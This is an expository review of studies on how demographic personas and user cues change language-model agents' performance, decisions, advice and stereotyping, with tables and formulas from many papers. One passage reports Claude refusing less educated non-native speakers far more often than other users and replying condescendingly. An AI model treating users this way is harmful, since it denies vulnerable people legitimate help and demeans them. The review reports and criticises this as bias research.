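An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, such as running commands or searching an online shop. Cao, Sun and Yue (2025), in *From Biased Chatbots to Biased Agents*, gave 23 personas to agents based on GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B. The personas named a gender, a race or region of origin, a religion or a profession. The five tasks were finding and moving objects in a simulated home, shopping online, playing a card game, operating a computer through typed commands, and querying a database.

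The largest changes were in the card game:

| Card game score | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 78.2 | 71.2 | 61.7 |
| Black | 70.9 | 65.6 | 45.8 |
| White | 66.7 | 77.0 | 37.9 |
| Asian | 67.0 | 47.8 | 57.9 |
| From Africa | 70.6 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| From Europe | 70.1 | 58.7 | 52.0 |
| From America | 59.1 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

DeepSeek scored 26.2 points lower when assigned the persona of someone from Africa than with no persona, the largest drop in the study. But the white persona had the lowest score in Qwen and the highest in DeepSeek, so the results do not follow a single stereotype.

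Seventeen of the 18 scores were lower with a persona than without one. To assign a persona, the researchers added an exchange in which the user named the role and the model agreed to help. The baseline had no such exchange, so the extra text could have lowered the scores regardless of which identity it named. The study did not include a neutral persona, such as "a human", to test this.

The study also reports no repeated runs or significance tests, so it does not show that the drops exceed ordinary variation between runs. The paper does not give the number of card games played. Over several hundred games, chance would be very unlikely to produce a 26-point difference, but over 20 games, two runs of the same agent could easily differ by 15 points.

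Every household-task score in the paper's table of racial and regional personas is an even whole number, which suggests that there were 50 tasks. GPT-4o-mini succeeded on 52 percent of them without a persona. With a male persona, it reached 88 percent of that baseline, which would be three fewer tasks, and with a female persona 108 percent, or two more. Cao, Sun and Yue connect the male persona's lower score to stereotypes about housework, but a difference of five tasks out of 50 could easily be chance.

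### Choices that follow the group

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) compares a model's statements about groups with the decisions it makes when assigned the identity of a group member. It uses four decisions that have no right answer: whether to evacuate when a flood is possible but not certain, whether to join a protest against official advice, whether to share a negative article about a political opponent, and whether to train as an astronaut or a plumber.

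The method has two steps. First, the model receives an attribute, such as "female", and writes 100 different people who have it, each with a name, a background and a personality. Then it plays each person and makes the decision. For each combination of a decision and a type of identity (gender, race or politics), the researchers calculated the demographic parity difference:

DPD = highest decision rate of any group − lowest decision rate of any group

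With GPT-4o, 99 of the 100 Asian agents followed the advice not to join the protest, while none of the Black or Native American agents did. The demographic parity difference (DPD) is therefore 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

For comparison, the researchers described a decision and asked the model which group the person most likely belonged to, with "unknown" as one of the options. The table shows in how many of the 12 combinations each model had a significant bias.

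| Model | When asked about groups | When playing members of them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 11 |

Successive OpenAI models became less likely to state a stereotype but more likely to act one out. Part of this difference comes from the format, because a model could answer "unknown" to the direct question but an agent had to choose. GPT-3's agents mostly made the same choice whatever their description, so its low score in the last column isn't a sign of fairness. It may have been worse at playing a character.

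The agents' behavior also depended on which part of their identity the prompt mentioned. With GPT-4o, 73 percent of agents evacuated when the prompt stated only their gender, compared with 39 percent when it stated only their politics. Real people have both, so the two groups of agents cannot both represent the same population.

Much of the effect arose when the model wrote the personas. In the flood scenario, the prompt for writing a persona asked how likely the person would be to evacuate and in what circumstances, so the description could determine the later decision. When Li, Shirado and Das removed that question, or gave the agents only a name and an attribute, GPT-4o's evacuation decisions no longer differed significantly by gender or race. Politics, however, often affected decisions even without a written persona.

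For six of these differences, the researchers found several studies of human behavior that agreed on the direction, such as women evacuating more often than men, and GPT-4o matched all six. They could not compare their sizes, but the model's near-unanimous groups are unlikely to be realistic.

Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to everyday life in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*. They took activities from a US government survey of how people spend their time and had GPT-5.4 write a decision for each, such as whether to give a feverish child medicine or call a nurse. GPT-5.4 then played 20 people from each group. The groups' choices differed significantly in 506 decisions. For example, only a quarter of the very conservative agents filled in the census online, while all the agents with other political views did. In almost half of the decisions,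 at least one group was unanimous.

These cases do not show how common such differences are, because when a scenario produced no significant difference, the software could rewrite it up to three times and try again. The researchers did not adjust for the repeated attempts. But the cases are unlikely to be mostly due to chance, because in a set of 306, the order of the groups' choices reappeared 93 percent of the time in Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94 percent in Qwen3.8-Max.

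The researchers then showed pairs of these cases to 500 Americans and asked which one more deserved an AI-bias review. Participants chose the same case 52.9 percent of the time, barely more than the 50 percent expected by chance. Some passed over a case because they thought the stereotype was true. In one case, women were more likely than men to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger came to the door. One participant objected that this portrayed women as scared, while another thought the portrayal was fitting. Like the annotators who screened LIGHT's personas, such reviewers can miss a stereotype they share.

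### Smaller effects on hate-speech judgments

Personas had much less influence when the model had to judge a text. In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) had three models classify 500 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech. They used 21 personas, each with one attribute, ran everything three times and compared the labels with those of human annotators.

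Personas affected GPT-OSS-120B least. In Mistral-Medium, 11 of the 21 personas significantly improved the labels, while in Qwen3-32B, 16 made them significantly worse. All three models tended to rate posts as more harmful than the annotators had. The personas with the best scores, including the right-wing, male and white ones, flagged fewer posts, so their advantage may come from leniency rather than better judgment.

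Yang and colleagues measured agreement between personas with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. In Mistral-Medium, alpha was 0.83 among the racial personas and 0.84 between the man and the woman, but only 0.57 among the political personas. The political personas also agreed least in GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.81. In Qwen3-32B, the political and education personas tied for the lowest agreement, at 0.52.

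The assigned persona often changed the models' style more than their judgments. In one example, GPT-OSS-120B, playing a person with no formal education, began, "I ain't never been to school much", and then gave a fairly standard analysis of whether a post was offensive.

On two less sensitive tasks, Yang and colleagues could compare personas with real annotators of the same age group and ethnicity. A matching persona did not reliably bring a model's answers closer to those of the annotators. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025) also found few differences between personas on a questionnaire about attitudes to gender and sex minorities. The choice of model mattered more, with Qwen 2.5 giving more conservative answers than GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1.

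The contrast with Li, Shirado and Das's agents probably arises because those agents' decisions depend more on their personas. A hate-speech classifier applies a definition to a post, and its persona is a few words long. An agent choosing whether to stay or leave has little information except its character, which the model has already filled out with stereotypes.

The newest models in any of these experiments are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-Max, but the study that tested them measured their choices rather than their accuracy. It is therefore still unknown how much accuracy today's strongest models lose when they take on an identity.

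### Whether a measured effect carries over

Developers often replace models and rewrite prompts, so a bias test is more useful if its results still hold after these changes. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined this in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* They tested 57 attributes, from gender and religion to sleep quality and appetite for risk, on questions with two possible answers, A and B.

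They measured the effect of changing one attribute as a difference in log odds. For a question q and two personas, P₁ and P₂, that differ only in that attribute:

effect = log [p(A | q, P₁) / p(B | q, P₁)] − log [p(A | q, P₂) / p(B | q, P₂)]

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.8 when assigned a cautious persona and 0.5 when assigned a risk-taking one. The effect is the difference in log-odds, log 4 − log 1, or about 1.39. If the attribute makes no difference, the effect is zero.

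The researchers used seven pairs of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each pair consisted of a base model, trained only to predict text, and the same model after post-training. They predicted the post-trained model's effects by multiplying the base model's effects by a single number, which they fitted on 181 questions and tested on 45 new ones. The score compares each predicted effect, ŷ, with the real one, y:

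Q² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy²

Predictions for the seven models scored between 0.62 and 0.79, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is the score for predicting that personas have no effect. The effects of a persona on new questions were therefore fairly predictable from the same model's earlier version. Using a separate multiplier for each attribute and type of question reliably improved the prediction for only two models, OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, and only slightly.

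Predictions from a different model were much worse. When Zhou and colleagues rescaled the effects measured in one post-trained model to fit another, the median score was 0.47. In 40 of the 42 combinations, these predictions were significantly worse than those from the target model's own base version. Only the prediction from Tülu 3 to Llama 3.1, which share a base model, clearly succeeded.

Rewording the prompt also made old measurements less useful. In one test, the researchers described the persona in the third person and changed the wording of the question. In all six models tested, multipliers fitted to the new prompt predicted its effects better than rescaled old ones. The old and new multipliers had correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, mainly because they shared a large average. Once the researchers removed that average, the correlations fell to between 0.15 and 0.63. Changing only the worked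 examples in the prompt often left the old measurements just as useful.

The length of the persona also mattered. In the base models, adding or changing one trait in a full character profile had only 2 to 10 percent of the effect it had by itself. Tests with one-line personas could therefore greatly overstate the effect of a single trait in a detailed persona.

These experiments used small models and questions without right answers, so they do not directly show whether other models would lose accuracy as GPT-3.5 did. Results from larger models suggest that they might not. GPT-4-Turbo showed little of the disability gap found in GPT-3.5, and the same racial persona helped one card-playing agent and hurt another.

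The crowd audit seems to conflict with this, because its differences between groups reappeared in two other companies' models, Gemini and Qwen. But both models played the people that GPT-5.4 had written. The replication therefore shows that different models draw similar conclusions from the same detailed description, but it didn't test whether they would have written the same one. A developer who reuses written personas across models should check the descriptions for stereotypes.

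The result of a bias audit applies only to the model and prompt tested. A developer who changes either needs to test again, using personas with the wording and length that real users will encounter. The test should include a neutral persona such as "a human" and enough repeated runs to show how much scores vary by chance.

But a very small retest can be misleading. With only eight questions per attribute, Zhou and colleagues usually got better predictions by rescaling the old measurements than by updating them attribute by attribute. With 64 questions per attribute, updating was better in all 12 settings, but it took about 36,700 prompts for each pair of models.

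## When the persona describes the user

Personas lead to unfair treatment most directly when they describe the user, because the person described also receives the answer. Users are unlikely to notice, since each sees only their own reply. For example, a Black job seeker who is given a low salary suggestion cannot see what the model would have suggested to someone else.

### How a model learns about the user

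In PersonaChat, researchers supplied the partner's persona in a few sentences. A current chatbot can assemble a user's persona from several sources. ChatGPT lets users write a profile, called Custom Instructions, and its Memory feature saves facts from earlier conversations, including some that users only mention in passing. Eloundou and colleagues report that the most common single memory was the user's name, and that ChatGPT had access to a name in about 15 percent of chats in 2024. Inflection's chatbot Pi asked every user for a first name.

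A model can also infer attributes that nobody stated. A first name often suggests a gender or race, and a dialect or the topics of earlier conversations can too. Developers sometimes use such guesses on purpose. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company trained the model to apply stricter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders when a user is "known or predicted to be under 18".

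Users can delete a saved memory, but they cannot delete a guess the model makes from their dialect, and they may never learn that it made one.

### Does the attribute bear on the need?

Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) note in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that researchers broadly agree that fairness depends on context. No list of permitted attributes will therefore work for every request. A more useful test is whether the attribute is relevant to what the user needs from this particular answer. One way to check is to change only the attribute and consider whether a knowledgeable and well-meaning person would answer differently.

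Suppose a user asks how vaccines work and adds, "I'm ten years old." A good teacher would use short sentences and leave out words like "antigen", because most ten-year-olds couldn't follow the adult version. If the user writes "I'm Hispanic" instead, a simpler reply would just give them less information, because ethnicity has no bearing on how much immunology someone can follow.

The same attribute can matter for one request and not for another:

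| Request | Attribute | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| How do vaccines work? | Age ten | Yes, in wording and detail |
| How do vaccines work? | Ethnicity | No |
| What salary should I ask for, given this job, city and experience? | Gender | No |
| I'm exhausted and nauseous. Should I see a doctor? | Gender | Possibly |
| Which of these four answers is correct? | Education | No, though the explanation might |

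The medical case comes from *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026), which notes that these symptoms can signal a heart attack in women.

An average difference between groups is usually a poor reason to adapt a response. Even if one ethnic group in a country were less fluent in English on average, a user's own message would be better evidence of how well that user reads English. The model can adapt to the message or ask the user.

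When the attribute does matter but the model has only guessed it, the harm from a wrong guess also matters. A system that misjudges age can either deny an adult some content or leave a teenager without a protection, and a developer has to weigh those two errors against each other. Guessing an ethnicity to simplify an explanation has no benefit to weigh against the errors.

### Two early studies that seemed to disagree

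Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI had six of the company's models answer 1.1 million real ChatGPT prompts as if the users had different names. GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies to two names and judged whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would reflect a harmful stereotype. It was not told which reply had gone to which name.

Chatbot replies vary by chance, so some pairs will look stereotyped even if the name has no effect. The researchers therefore subtracted the pairs that would be stereotyped if the names were swapped:

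net rate = rate of stereotyped pairs − rate of reverse-stereotyped pairs

One of their prompts used the abbreviation "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If a model picks each meaning half the time for both men and women, a quarter of the pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another quarter will do the reverse, so the net rate is zero. If the model instead picks engineering for 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women, the rates are 36 percent (0.6 · 0.6) and 16 percent (0.4 · 0.4), and the net rate is 20 percent.

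The net rates for gender were below 0.1 percent on a random sample of chats. They were highest for open-ended tasks such as writing a story, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2 percent and the other models stayed below 1 percent. Before reinforcement learning, the models' rates were roughly 3 to 12 times as high. In GPT-4o mini, rates were about twice as high when the name came from Memory as when it came from Custom Instructions. The researchers found no significant differences between genders or races in accuracy, clarity or other aspects of quality.

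The results on race are less certain than those on gender. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.86 for gender stereotypes, but at only 0.34 for comparisons between Hispanic and White names.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, placing a short biography of the user before each question. On the misconception questions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users described as less educated and for those described as non-native English speakers than when they had no biography. On the science questions, the drop for less educated users was clearest in Claude.

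Claude also refused to answer less educated non-native speakers almost 11 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent without a biography. The researchers found condescending, patronizing or mocking language in 44 percent of its refusals to less educated users. In one reply, Claude said the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The other two models rarely refused anyone.

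This treatment fails the test above. A user's education might justify a plainer explanation, but it doesn't change which answer is correct. The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain because few people introduce themselves with a biography before asking a question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the biographies a language model wrote for them were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results. They were still concerned that ChatGPT's Memory could produce similar effects by giving the model personal details in every conversation.

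All these models are now old. The two studies also used different questions and measures, so several things could explain why only one found a gap in quality. One possible explanation is how the model learns about the user, since a name only hints at a group, while a biography describes a member of it at length.

### The same group, signaled in different ways

In January 2026, two teams published comparisons of such cues. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2 on 14.8 million prompts. In each prompt, a user asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether someone's conduct was illegal. The researchers chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender, so they could treat any difference between groups as bias.

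The researchers used four cues to indicate the user's demographic group. They added a saved memory with the user's name, added one with an explicit label such as "User is a Black male", began the prompt with an earlier conversation by a real person from the group, or translated the question into African American English.

Conclusions about bias often depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of model and task, at least two cues led to opposite conclusions about whether Black or White users received more favorable advice, with 95 percent confidence intervals that did not overlap. Results for gender also conflicted in this way in eight of the nine combinations. An audit using a single cue would have found bias in the opposite direction from most cues 32 percent of the time for race and 23 percent for gender.

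The result that most cues produce is not necessarily right, and some of these reversals involve only small differences. When the cue to race was a name or an earlier conversation, Black and White users usually received nearly the same advice. Dialect and explicit labels produced the larger differences.

To find out why, Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often each model identified the user as Black when the cue was meant to signal a Black user. The ranges cover three lists of names.

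| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Name | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

A test that uses names to signal a group may find little bias only because the model has not connected the name with the group. For GPT-5.2, the race the model guessed was associated with a salary difference of $1,239, while the race the cue was meant to signal had no significant effect of its own.

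But a model can treat a group differently without identifying it. OLMo never guessed that a user writing in African American English was Black, yet the dialect changed its advice more than it changed the advice of the other two models. Translating a question into the dialect changed its grammar and vocabulary, and a prompt's reading level predicted the advice in all nine combinations. Stopping a model from inferring race would not fix this, and worse advice would still disadvantage speakers of the dialect, whatever caused it.

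Weeber and colleagues compared six cues to the user's group. Four used either a name or an explicit statement of the group, placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. The other two were earlier conversations, written by either people or language models. They tested seven models, including Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 3 27B and GPT-4o mini, on four datasets covering personal advice, medical claims to check, moral judgments about everyday disputes, and writing on political issues.

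Of 24 comparisons by gender, race or age, one showed a significant difference with a name in the system prompt, nine with human conversations, and 20 with an explicit statement in the user's message. The models may have treated the explicit statement as a request to tailor the answer. When the user's age was explicit, for example, older users received salary suggestions up to $5,000 higher on average. With some cues, non-binary users got answers that were more than five percentage points less accurate than men's on the moral judgments and medical claims.

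Which groups were treated differently also depended on the cue. Human conversations produced a difference in nine comparisons, and in seven of those no other cue produced exactly the same difference.

Weeber and colleagues found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, while Tonneau and colleagues found values as low as 0.49 for dialect. Weeber and colleagues correlated the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question, whereas Tonneau and colleagues correlated how much each cue changed the answer from the one given without a cue. Audits are meant to measure that change, so the lower figures are more informative about bias.

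An explicit label makes it easy to find out whether a model reacts to a group at all, but it may overstate the effect on users who never mention their group. A name is a more realistic cue for a chatbot that stores names, but testing with names reveals little about how the model treats a user's dialect. A developer should test each cue that the product passes to the model and report the results separately.

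OpenAI still uses names in at least one test. The system card for its GPT-5.6 models (2026) describes an evaluation with more than 600 requests, each following a greeting such as "Hi, I'm Ashley". GPT-4o rates the difference between replies to male and female names for harmful stereotypes. OpenAI picked requests that had produced a lot of bias in GPT-4o mini. It estimated that they were about ten times as hard as ordinary use, so it divides the score by ten before publishing it.

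That factor may not hold for newer models, whose biases could appear in other requests. The test also gives the name in the conversation, so it would miss any extra effect of Memory like the one in GPT-4o mini. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT*, a summary of the 2024 study, acknowledges that information other than names probably affects fairness to users.

### What the model assumes about the user's expertise

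A model's assumptions about users may differ even when its answers to them look equal. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (August 2026), Fuentes and Mueller measured one such assumption directly in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They used 2,000 questions from 20 occupations, with additions such as "For reference, I'm a woman."

They first recorded the models' activations on sentences by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and by novices ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). Subtracting the novice average from the expert average gave a direction, e. The model's estimate of a user's expertise is how far its activations, h, lie along that direction:

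E = h · e / ‖e‖

They compared this estimate with the reading level of the reply, averaging two standard formulas. One is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text:

grade = 0.39 · (words per sentence) + 11.8 · (syllables per word) − 15.59

A reply with 20 words per sentence and 1.6 syllables per word scores about 11. Cutting these to 10 words and 1.3 syllables lowers the score to 3.7. That level would suit the ten-year-old but not an accountant asking about tax. The other formula also counts words that most fourth graders don't know.

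The expertise estimate affected the wording of the replies. Fuentes and Mueller raised the reading level by adding the expert direction to the activations of Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3 8B, and lowered it by subtracting that direction. The estimate mostly responded to facts that should matter. It was higher for adults than for children, and higher for people whose occupation was relevant to the question.

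The expertise estimate also shifted with attributes that should not matter, though not in a consistent direction. Gemma 2 2B gave White and Black users higher estimates than Hispanic and Asian users. Gemma 2 9B gave high estimates to Black, Hispanic and low-income users, the opposite of the usual stereotype. The evidence is weaker for gender and race than for income because a caption in the paper reports no significant differences for either. It is unclear whether the caption covers the expertise estimate or only the reading level.

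A user's race should make no difference once a model knows that the person asking about code is a developer. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, stating a relevant profession usually raised the estimate and narrowed the differences between groups, but in Gemma 2 9B it often did the reverse. Users therefore can't rely on stating their profession to protect themselves, although doing so generally narrowed the differences in reading level.

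The replies differed less than the estimates did. Their reading level hardly changed with race or gender, but it did change with stated income in all three models. A low-income accountant needs the same tax answer as a high-income one, so changing the reading level by income fails the test of justified adaptation.

An audit of reading levels alone would thus have missed most of the associations. The same estimate can also influence other decisions. In a separate task, the researchers asked the models whether to hire candidates for an IT job. Gemma 2 2B recommended hiring 50 percent of them, but 75 percent when the researchers added the expert direction and 25 percent when they subtracted it. Without this intervention, hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups, so the experiment shows how an association could cause harm but not that it did.

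The direction may also represent more than competence. In Llama, rejected candidates often had higher expertise estimates than accepted ones. Developers can use activations to decide where to look for unfair treatment, but they have to examine the replies to determine whether users receive it.

### What personalization can gain

Refusing to adapt to anyone could also make replies less helpful. Weeber and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Tan and colleagues that tailoring replies to demographic groups made them more helpful. Conditioning on the partner's persona helped little in PersonaChat, but speakers there had little reason to ask for advice. In OpenAI's tests of difficult conversations with teenagers, GPT-6 Astra followed the age-specific rules better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories. Both models had the protections for teenagers switched on, so the comparison shows progress between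 models but doesn't measure the benefit of knowing the user's age.

Many of the gains come from remembering what a particular person wants. This requires a model to tell a lasting preference from a passing remark. *Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called CORE that makes this decision explicitly. Given new evidence about the user, CORE can ignore it, wait until it is clearer, or update the stored profile.

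The profile holds a probability for each possible preference. If b(v) is the old probability of preference v and Δ(v) is how strongly the latest message supports it, the new probability is:

b′(v) ∝ b(v) · exp(g · Δ(v))

The number g is zero when the system does not update, and at most 1 when it does. Suppose the profile gives an 80 percent probability that a user prefers detailed answers and a 20 percent probability that the user prefers short ones. During a busy afternoon, the user twice asks for a quick reply, and each request supports short answers with Δ = 1 and detailed ones with Δ = 0. If g is 1 both times, the probability that the user prefers detailed answers falls to 60 percent and then to 35 percent, so the model would give short answers from then on. If the system identifies the requests as temporary, g is zero and the probability stays at 80 percent.

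CORE, trained on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, matched users' preferences better than the comparison methods on both PersonaChat and a dataset in which users reveal their preferences gradually. GPT-5.1 did the scoring, but human raters also supported the result.

CORE does not test fairness, but a profile of preferences has an advantage over one made of group labels. A memory that a user likes short answers or works as a nurse is directly relevant to many of that user's requests, while a memory that the user is a woman rarely is.

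## Whether following a persona closely produces stereotypes

A persona can specify behavior directly, as with a stored preference for short answers. If it gives a group label instead, the model has to infer what a member of that group would say, and the safest inference is usually whatever is most common in the group. Following such a persona more consistently could therefore also make the model's responses more stereotyped.

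### The argument from typicality

If consistency rules out unlikely replies, as it does in Dialogue NLI, the best reply is the typical one. As an invented example, suppose two groups are equal in size, and 70 percent of group A and 40 percent of group B favor a new tax. If a persona names only the speaker's group, a model that always gives the more likely answer will favor the tax when speaking as any member of A and oppose it when speaking as any member of B.

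| In favor | Group A | Group B | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points |
| Model | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100 points |

The average barely moves, but the gap more than triples.

Scoring replies one at a time rewards a model for always giving a group's likelier answer. If each reply is compared with the view of a randomly chosen member of the group, that model matches 70 percent of the time for A and 60 percent for B, or 65 percent on average. A model that favors the tax exactly as often as each group does would represent both groups correctly, but it would match only 58 percent of the time for A (0.7² + 0.3²) and 52 percent for B (0.4² + 0.6²), which is 10 points lower on average.

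The same rule can also erase a difference. If 70 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B favored the tax, the model would favor it when playing a member of either group, and the 10-point gap would disappear. Typical answers exaggerate a gap when the two groups have different majorities and hide it when they have the same one. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) treats stereotypes as exaggerations, which fits the first case, and tests whether they have a "kernel of truth".

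### What the persona leaves unsaid

Many personas can be followed without guessing what is typical of a group. PersonaChat's personas consist mostly of individual facts. If a persona includes "I have two dogs" and the user asks about pets, the consistent answer is the same whatever the speaker's gender or race. Likewise, if a persona includes an opinion on a tax, the model only has to repeat it. Even if the persona includes no such opinion, a judge that looks only for strict contradictions would not penalize an untypical one, because a member of a group can oppose a tax that most of the group supports. By this argument, consistency conflicts with avoiding stereotypes only where the persona leaves something out and the model or the judge fills the gap with what is typical.

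Models fill such gaps, but often with details that are not stereotypes. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) examined what 12 models inferred about 150 invented users. For users who fit common stereotypes, the rate of unsupported inferences was 44.8 percent, with 12.7 points from stereotypes and 32.1 from other fabrications. The rate was lower for users who defied stereotypes, at 37.0 percent, and it was lower in all 12 models.

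### When the persona is mostly a group label

Surveys allow a direct test of the arithmetic, because researchers know how real members of each group answered. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents to the US General Social Survey and the World Values Survey. They then compared how well group membership predicted the answers:

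η² = variation between group averages / total variation

In the tax example, η² is 0.15² / (0.55 · 0.45), or about 9 percent, for real people and 100 percent for the model. In the actual results, political views explained about 10 percent of the variation in Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60 to 69 percent of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, the figures were 1.5 percent and up to 67 percent. Most differences were much smaller. On the US questions, the median increase in η² was between 3 and 10 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt.

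The models' exaggerated answers were also no more accurate than a simple table of the most common answer for each kind of person. On the US survey, the table was right 58.9 percent of the time, and no model beat it. On the World Values Survey, the models were 11 to 22 points worse than the table. They were often wrong about what was typical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misidentified the group with the most extreme views in half of the US comparisons and 72 percent of the international ones. On one question, about the government's responsibility to provide for people, the model came closer to inventing a difference between education levels than to exaggerating one. Real answers differed by less than 5 points, but the model's differed by 74.

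Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested what happens when personas become more consistent. People mostly give the same answer when a survey asks them the same question ten days later. A model that draws its answers at random from its probabilities does so less often. To make it steadier, the researchers sharpened the probabilities:

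p̃ₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/τ)

Here pₖ is the original probability of answer k, p̃ₖ is the new one, and a smaller τ shifts more probability to the most likely answer. In the tax example, τ = 0.5 changes 70 and 40 percent to about 84 and 31 percent. With τ = 0.05, the setting that brought ordinary personas closest to human reliability, they become nearly 100 and 0 percent.

The real models behaved much as the arithmetic predicts. Sharpening made the personas of each party converge on that party's most common pattern of answers. Even without sharpening, party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as it does among people, and the ratio was highest for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling the model that real people hold mixed views, or making its answers more random, weakened the link between party and answers. But with such remedies, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B was only 33 to 59 percent as reliable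 as people. Developers using these methods had to give up either steady answers or a realistic range of opinions.

Some studies find exaggerated gaps between groups, but Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, found that 14 models made groups look more alike than they are. The models preserved differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes towards government and inequality. The errors were largest for religious affiliation and ethnic origin.

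The two designs differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Wang and colleagues gave the models eight of each respondent's earlier answers as well as a demographic profile, and they averaged the probabilities of all the possible answers. Both choices make the results less dependent on a single typical answer. Even so, the models relied heavily on the profile. When the researchers randomly swapped profiles between respondents, group differences mostly followed the profile in the prompt rather than the person whose earlier answers the model was given.

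A demographic label can also lead a model to reverse a real difference between groups. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared personas with a Korean survey. The personas matched the direction of the real difference between groups in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51.

### When the persona states something unusual

If conflict comes only from what a persona leaves out, stating an unusual view in the persona should remove the conflict. Liu, Diab and Fried (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, using personas that combined a group and a view, such as a political liberal who supports higher military spending. They called a persona incongruous if, in Pew Research Center surveys, members of the group were less likely than others to hold the view. Such combinations are common. Among Americans who identify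 as liberal or conservative, 44.5 percent hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side.

Seven models wrote statements in character, and GPT-4 classified each statement as supporting either the persona's stated view or the opposite one. Its classifications closely matched those of human judges. The table shows the average percentage of statements that supported the stated view.

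| Subject | View alone | View typical of the group | View unusual for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 91.6 | 92.5 | 75.9 |
| Race | 89.3 | 89.1 | 81.2 |
| Gender | 83.8 | 82.8 | 78.1 |

On average, the models followed the unusual personas 9.7 percentage points less often than the typical ones. Some statements expressed the view stereotypically associated with the group, even though the prompt specified the opposite. The first column shows that the models could express a political view well when no group was attached to it. Adding a group that usually holds the view made little difference, but adding one that usually rejects it lowered the score by almost 16 points.

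This result weakens the reply, because the persona fully specified the view in question. But it also counts against the idea that following a persona produces stereotypes, because the model made the stereotyped statement when it failed to follow the persona. A more faithful model would have stereotyped less. GPT-3.5, which followed personas best overall, showed almost no difference on race or gender, though it still lost 16.5 points on politics.

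GPT-3.5 usually took the side expected of the persona, but its statements for the same persona were very similar to one another. The average semantic distance between them was 0.19, compared with 0.54 for the most varied model, the 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 2. All seven models are now old, and the experiment reduced each issue to two opposing views, which may have encouraged simple portrayals.

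### Caricature

A persona can express the right view and still talk about little except its identity. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) call this caricature in *CoMPosT* and measure it in two steps. The first, individuation, tests whether a classifier can distinguish the persona's replies from those of an unspecified "person". If it can't, the replies don't count as caricature.

The second step measures exaggeration. The researchers collect words typical of the persona when it has no assigned topic, and words typical of the topic when an unspecified person discusses it. These define a direction running from the topic to the persona. Let s be the average similarity to that direction of the replies under test, t that of an unspecified person's replies on the topic, and p that of the persona's replies with no topic. Then:

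exaggeration = (s − t) / (p − t)

A score of 0 means the persona discusses the topic as anyone would, and a score of 1 means it talks as if it had been given no topic. If s is 0.3, t is 0.1 and p is 0.5, the score is 0.5.

Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write forum comments as 15 personas. The nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest for caricature on average, while the man and woman personas scored low. In one example, nonbinary personas commenting on computers and electronics wrote mainly about identity. Broad topics such as health produced more caricature than specific ones such as overcoming a fear of driving, probably because a specific question gives the model more to talk about.

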